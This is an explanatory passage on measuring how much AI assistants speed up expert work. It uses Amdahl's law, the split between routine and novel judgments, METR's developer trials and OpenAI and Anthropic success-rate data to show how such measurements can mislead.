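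The general formula weights each kind of work by its share of the hours. If w is the share of unassisted hours that one kind of work takes and s is its speedup, then

total speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

In the example, this is 1 / (0.333/5 + 0.667/1.1), or 1.49.

Amdahl's law is the special case in which part of the work doesn't speed up at all. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. If a share p of the hours speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays the same,

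total speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If an assistant speeds up only routine judgments, and these take a fraction p of the team's hours, the total speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). Routine judgments take a third of the team's hours, so making them instantaneous would give a total speedup of 1.5.

The choice of weights matters in real data too. When Anthropic estimated which jobs AI affects most, it first looked at how many of each job's tasks people bring to its model, Claude. It then accounted for how often workers do each task, how long the task takes and how often Claude succeeds. This raised the estimates for data entry keyers and radiologists and lowered them for teachers and software developers.

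### Whose time the assistant saves

Even a correctly calculated total can overstate what specialists save if an organisation divides the work by seniority. If the same experts make all 100 judgments, they save 33% of their time. But if junior staff make the routine judgments, the specialists who make the novel ones save only 7 of their 80 hours, or 9%.

The difference affects how much novel work the organisation can review. Experts who make all the judgments could use the 39 hours they save to make 10 more novel judgments a month, while specialists who make only novel judgments could make just two more. The junior staff save 32 hours, but that time helps with novel work only if they can do it.

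Experts could also spend all 39 hours on more routine judgments. They would then make about 490 judgments in the time that 100 used to take, but no more novel ones than before. Measured by completed reviews, the team would appear nearly five times as productive.

Software companies can overstate productivity gains when they count lines of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

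Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much more research an eightfold increase in code represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa then assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. He also allowed for AI-written code being longer than necessary, which lowered it to about 2. These estimates depend on Kwa's assumptions, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

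In Kwa's model, Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which extra code is useless without a matching increase in everything else. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their code output, so an eightfold increase rules out that case. Reviewing a fixed set of outputs is closer to the extreme case, because no number of verdicts on routine contracts can replace a verdict on a new kind of safety test.

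### When novel work speeds up more

The average speedup per judgment can also understate the speedup in total hours. Suppose the assistant speeds up the team's routine judgments by a factor of 1.2 and its novel ones by a factor of 3. The average speedup is then 1.56, but total time falls from 120 hours to 60, a speedup of 2. Novel work falls from 67% of the hours to 44%.

Average time savings could understate what experts save on novel work if an assistant takes a fixed amount of time to use. Suppose it halves the time an expert needs to think about any output, but its report takes 15 minutes to read. A half-hour judgment would still take half an hour, while a four-hour judgment would take two and a quarter hours, a speedup of about 1.8. An assistant that mostly searches for related work might also save more time on novel outputs, because an expert who sees the same kind of output every day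 has little to look up.

The total speedup always lies between the speedups for routine and novel work, so it overstates the saving on novel work when novel work has the lower speedup and understates it when novel work has the higher one.

The average speedup per judgment is harder to interpret. If routine work speeds up by a factor of 1.2, the average understates the total speedup when novel work speeds up by a factor of between 1.2 and 9.6. Above 9.6 it overstates the total again, because routine judgments then take most of the time. Organisations can't tell from the average alone whether it is too high or too low, so they need to time routine and novel work separately.

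### A changing mix

The team in the first example might also face more novel work as AI use spreads. In the table, the speedups stay at 5 and 1.1, and only the number of novel judgments changes.

| Novel judgments per 100 | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 81 | 1.49 |
| 30 | 155 | 116 | 1.34 |
| 40 | 190 | 151 | 1.25 |

With 40 novel judgments, the team works 151 hours with AI. The same work would have taken 190 hours without it, so the assistant saves 39 hours. However, the team's timesheets would show a 26% increase after the assistant arrived, because the team worked 120 hours before, when the mix was easier. Someone might misread that increase as the assistant slowing people down. The organisation can use the increase from 120 to 151 hours to work out how many experts it needs, and the comparison with 190 hours to judge whether the assistant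 is worth having.

Handing over all the routine work distorts the figures in another way. If an AI judge made all 80 routine judgments, the experts' total time would fall from 120 hours to 73, but their average time per judgment would triple, from 1.2 hours to 3.6, because only the slow ones would be left.

AI companies expect a shift of this kind in their own research. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened there.

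A growing volume of work has a similar effect. With a total speedup of 1.5, the same reviewers can handle 50% more outputs. If AI doubles the number of outputs without changing the mix, the team needs 161 hours instead of 120.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still benefiting from AI, but the time needed to review their code had grown several times faster than those benefits. An increase in unusual code could explain this, but so could more code, worse code or longer waits for a reviewer.

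AI can also do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. But this estimate is about errors caught, and we can infer little from it about how many hours human reviewers save.

### Experienced workers

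Most studies that time people with and without AI concern doing work rather than reviewing it. One of the best known, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered 5,179 customer support agents. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that an AI assistant raised their productivity overall and helped newer and less skilled agents most, but did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a field experiment at Alibaba, adds that the agents in the earlier study handled relatively long and complex technical problems and that the main measure was problems solved per hour.

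Like the result for radiologists in Singapore, this pattern concerns people's experience and doesn't show whether novelty affects the savings. Researchers would have to compare the same people's savings on familiar and unfamiliar problems to find out.

METR ran two trials with experienced programmers. In the first, developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The second trial began in August 2025, and METR (2026) gives the results of both.

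| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, AI slowed down people who knew their projects well. The later results suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero change. METR thinks developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. The figures are averages over all kinds of task, so they don't show whether developers saved less time on unusual ones.

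The developers in the first trial also badly misjudged their own savings, thinking AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This is a good reason to be cautious about the survey of ICML reviewers, most of whom said AI saved them time. Misjudgment may be a particular problem with novel outputs, since the reviewer has no similar job for comparison.

### Success rates by type of task

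OpenAI's data do separate types of research task. In November, OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

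Of the two, monitoring is more like reviewing, because the agent's job is to notice problems. But OpenAI sorted the tasks by type of work rather than novelty, and an unusual training failure may be much harder to notice than a common one.

Success rates aren't time savings either, but a simple model connects them. Suppose a person would need t hours to do a task, an agent succeeds with probability q, and checking its result takes v hours. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. The expected time is then

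v + (1 − q) × t

Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking an agent's result takes half an hour, and a person does the task by hand if the agent fails. With a 79% success rate, the expected time is 1.1 hours, a speedup of 2.7. With a 25% success rate, it is 2.75 hours, a speedup of 1.1. If checking took an hour instead, using the agent with the 25% success rate would take longer than working without it. An agent saves time only if its success rate is greater than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

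Novelty could therefore reduce the savings by making the agent fail more often and by making its results take longer to check. Formal proofs largely avoid the second problem. In the model, the person always notices failures and failed attempts are worthless, but neither assumption is quite true. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so people often rescue part of an agent's work.

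Longer tasks have lower success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Anthropic found the same pattern in its January 2026 study of how people use Claude. But people can still save more hours on longer tasks. Ignoring time spent on checking, succeeding at 46% of three-hour tasks saves 1.4 hours per attempt, while succeeding at 35% of six-hour tasks saves 2.1.

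Some of Anthropic's results suggest that the gap between routine and open-ended work may be closing. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two or three days.

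If a day is eight hours, that is an 8- to 12-fold speedup on a problem with an unfamiliar cause. But Anthropic picked the example, and another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded. Tracing a crash also has a clear test of success, because the jobs either run or they don't, while there is no such test for deciding whether an unusual experiment supports its conclusion.

### Which tasks get measured

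People choose which tasks to use AI for, so the time savings measured on those tasks may be higher or lower than what AI would save on the rest of their work.

Savings look too large when people use AI only where they expect it to help. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* describes a method in which Claude estimates how long each task would have taken a person without AI, and compares this with the time the person and Claude took together. The method can cover a wide variety of work, but it leaves out tasks that people never brought to Claude, and the time without AI is only an estimate.

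The same thing could happen with novel judgments. Suppose experts have 20 novel outputs to judge, each taking four hours without help. They use an assistant on the five that most resemble past work, judge those twice as fast, and review the other 15 unaided. The speedup measured from the assisted reviews alone would be 2, but the experts' total time on novel outputs would fall only from 80 hours to 70, a speedup of 1.14.

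Success rates can also rise without any improvement in the AI if people choose tasks more carefully. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled between March and October. Stronger models and better decisions about what to delegate could both explain the rise (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

METR had the opposite problem in its second trial, where more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

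A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold a few tasks on which it saves a lot of time. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will show no speedup.

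Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the true speedup. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count, and some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. These two problems could bias the results in either direction.

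A trial of expert review could have all these problems. Experts might refuse to review a long, unfamiliar paper without AI, or give up on the assistant after ten minutes and record the review as unassisted. Leaving those ten minutes out of the time spent with the assistant would overstate the time it saves.

As one remedy, METR is considering giving people fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. For expert review, researchers could collect a set of outputs, have specialists sort them into routine and novel before the trial, and randomly assign which ones each reviewer judges with AI. They would count all the time spent, including time on abandoned reviews, and score the verdicts to check whether faster reviews were worse.

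Such a trial would have to be large. METR's second trial covered more than 800 tasks, yet its interval for the new developers was 24 percentage points wide. Splitting those tasks equally into routine and novel ones would widen the interval for each group to about 34 points, too wide to distinguish the 9% saving in the first example from no saving. Scoring the verdicts on novel outputs could be even harder, because experts may not agree on the right answers.
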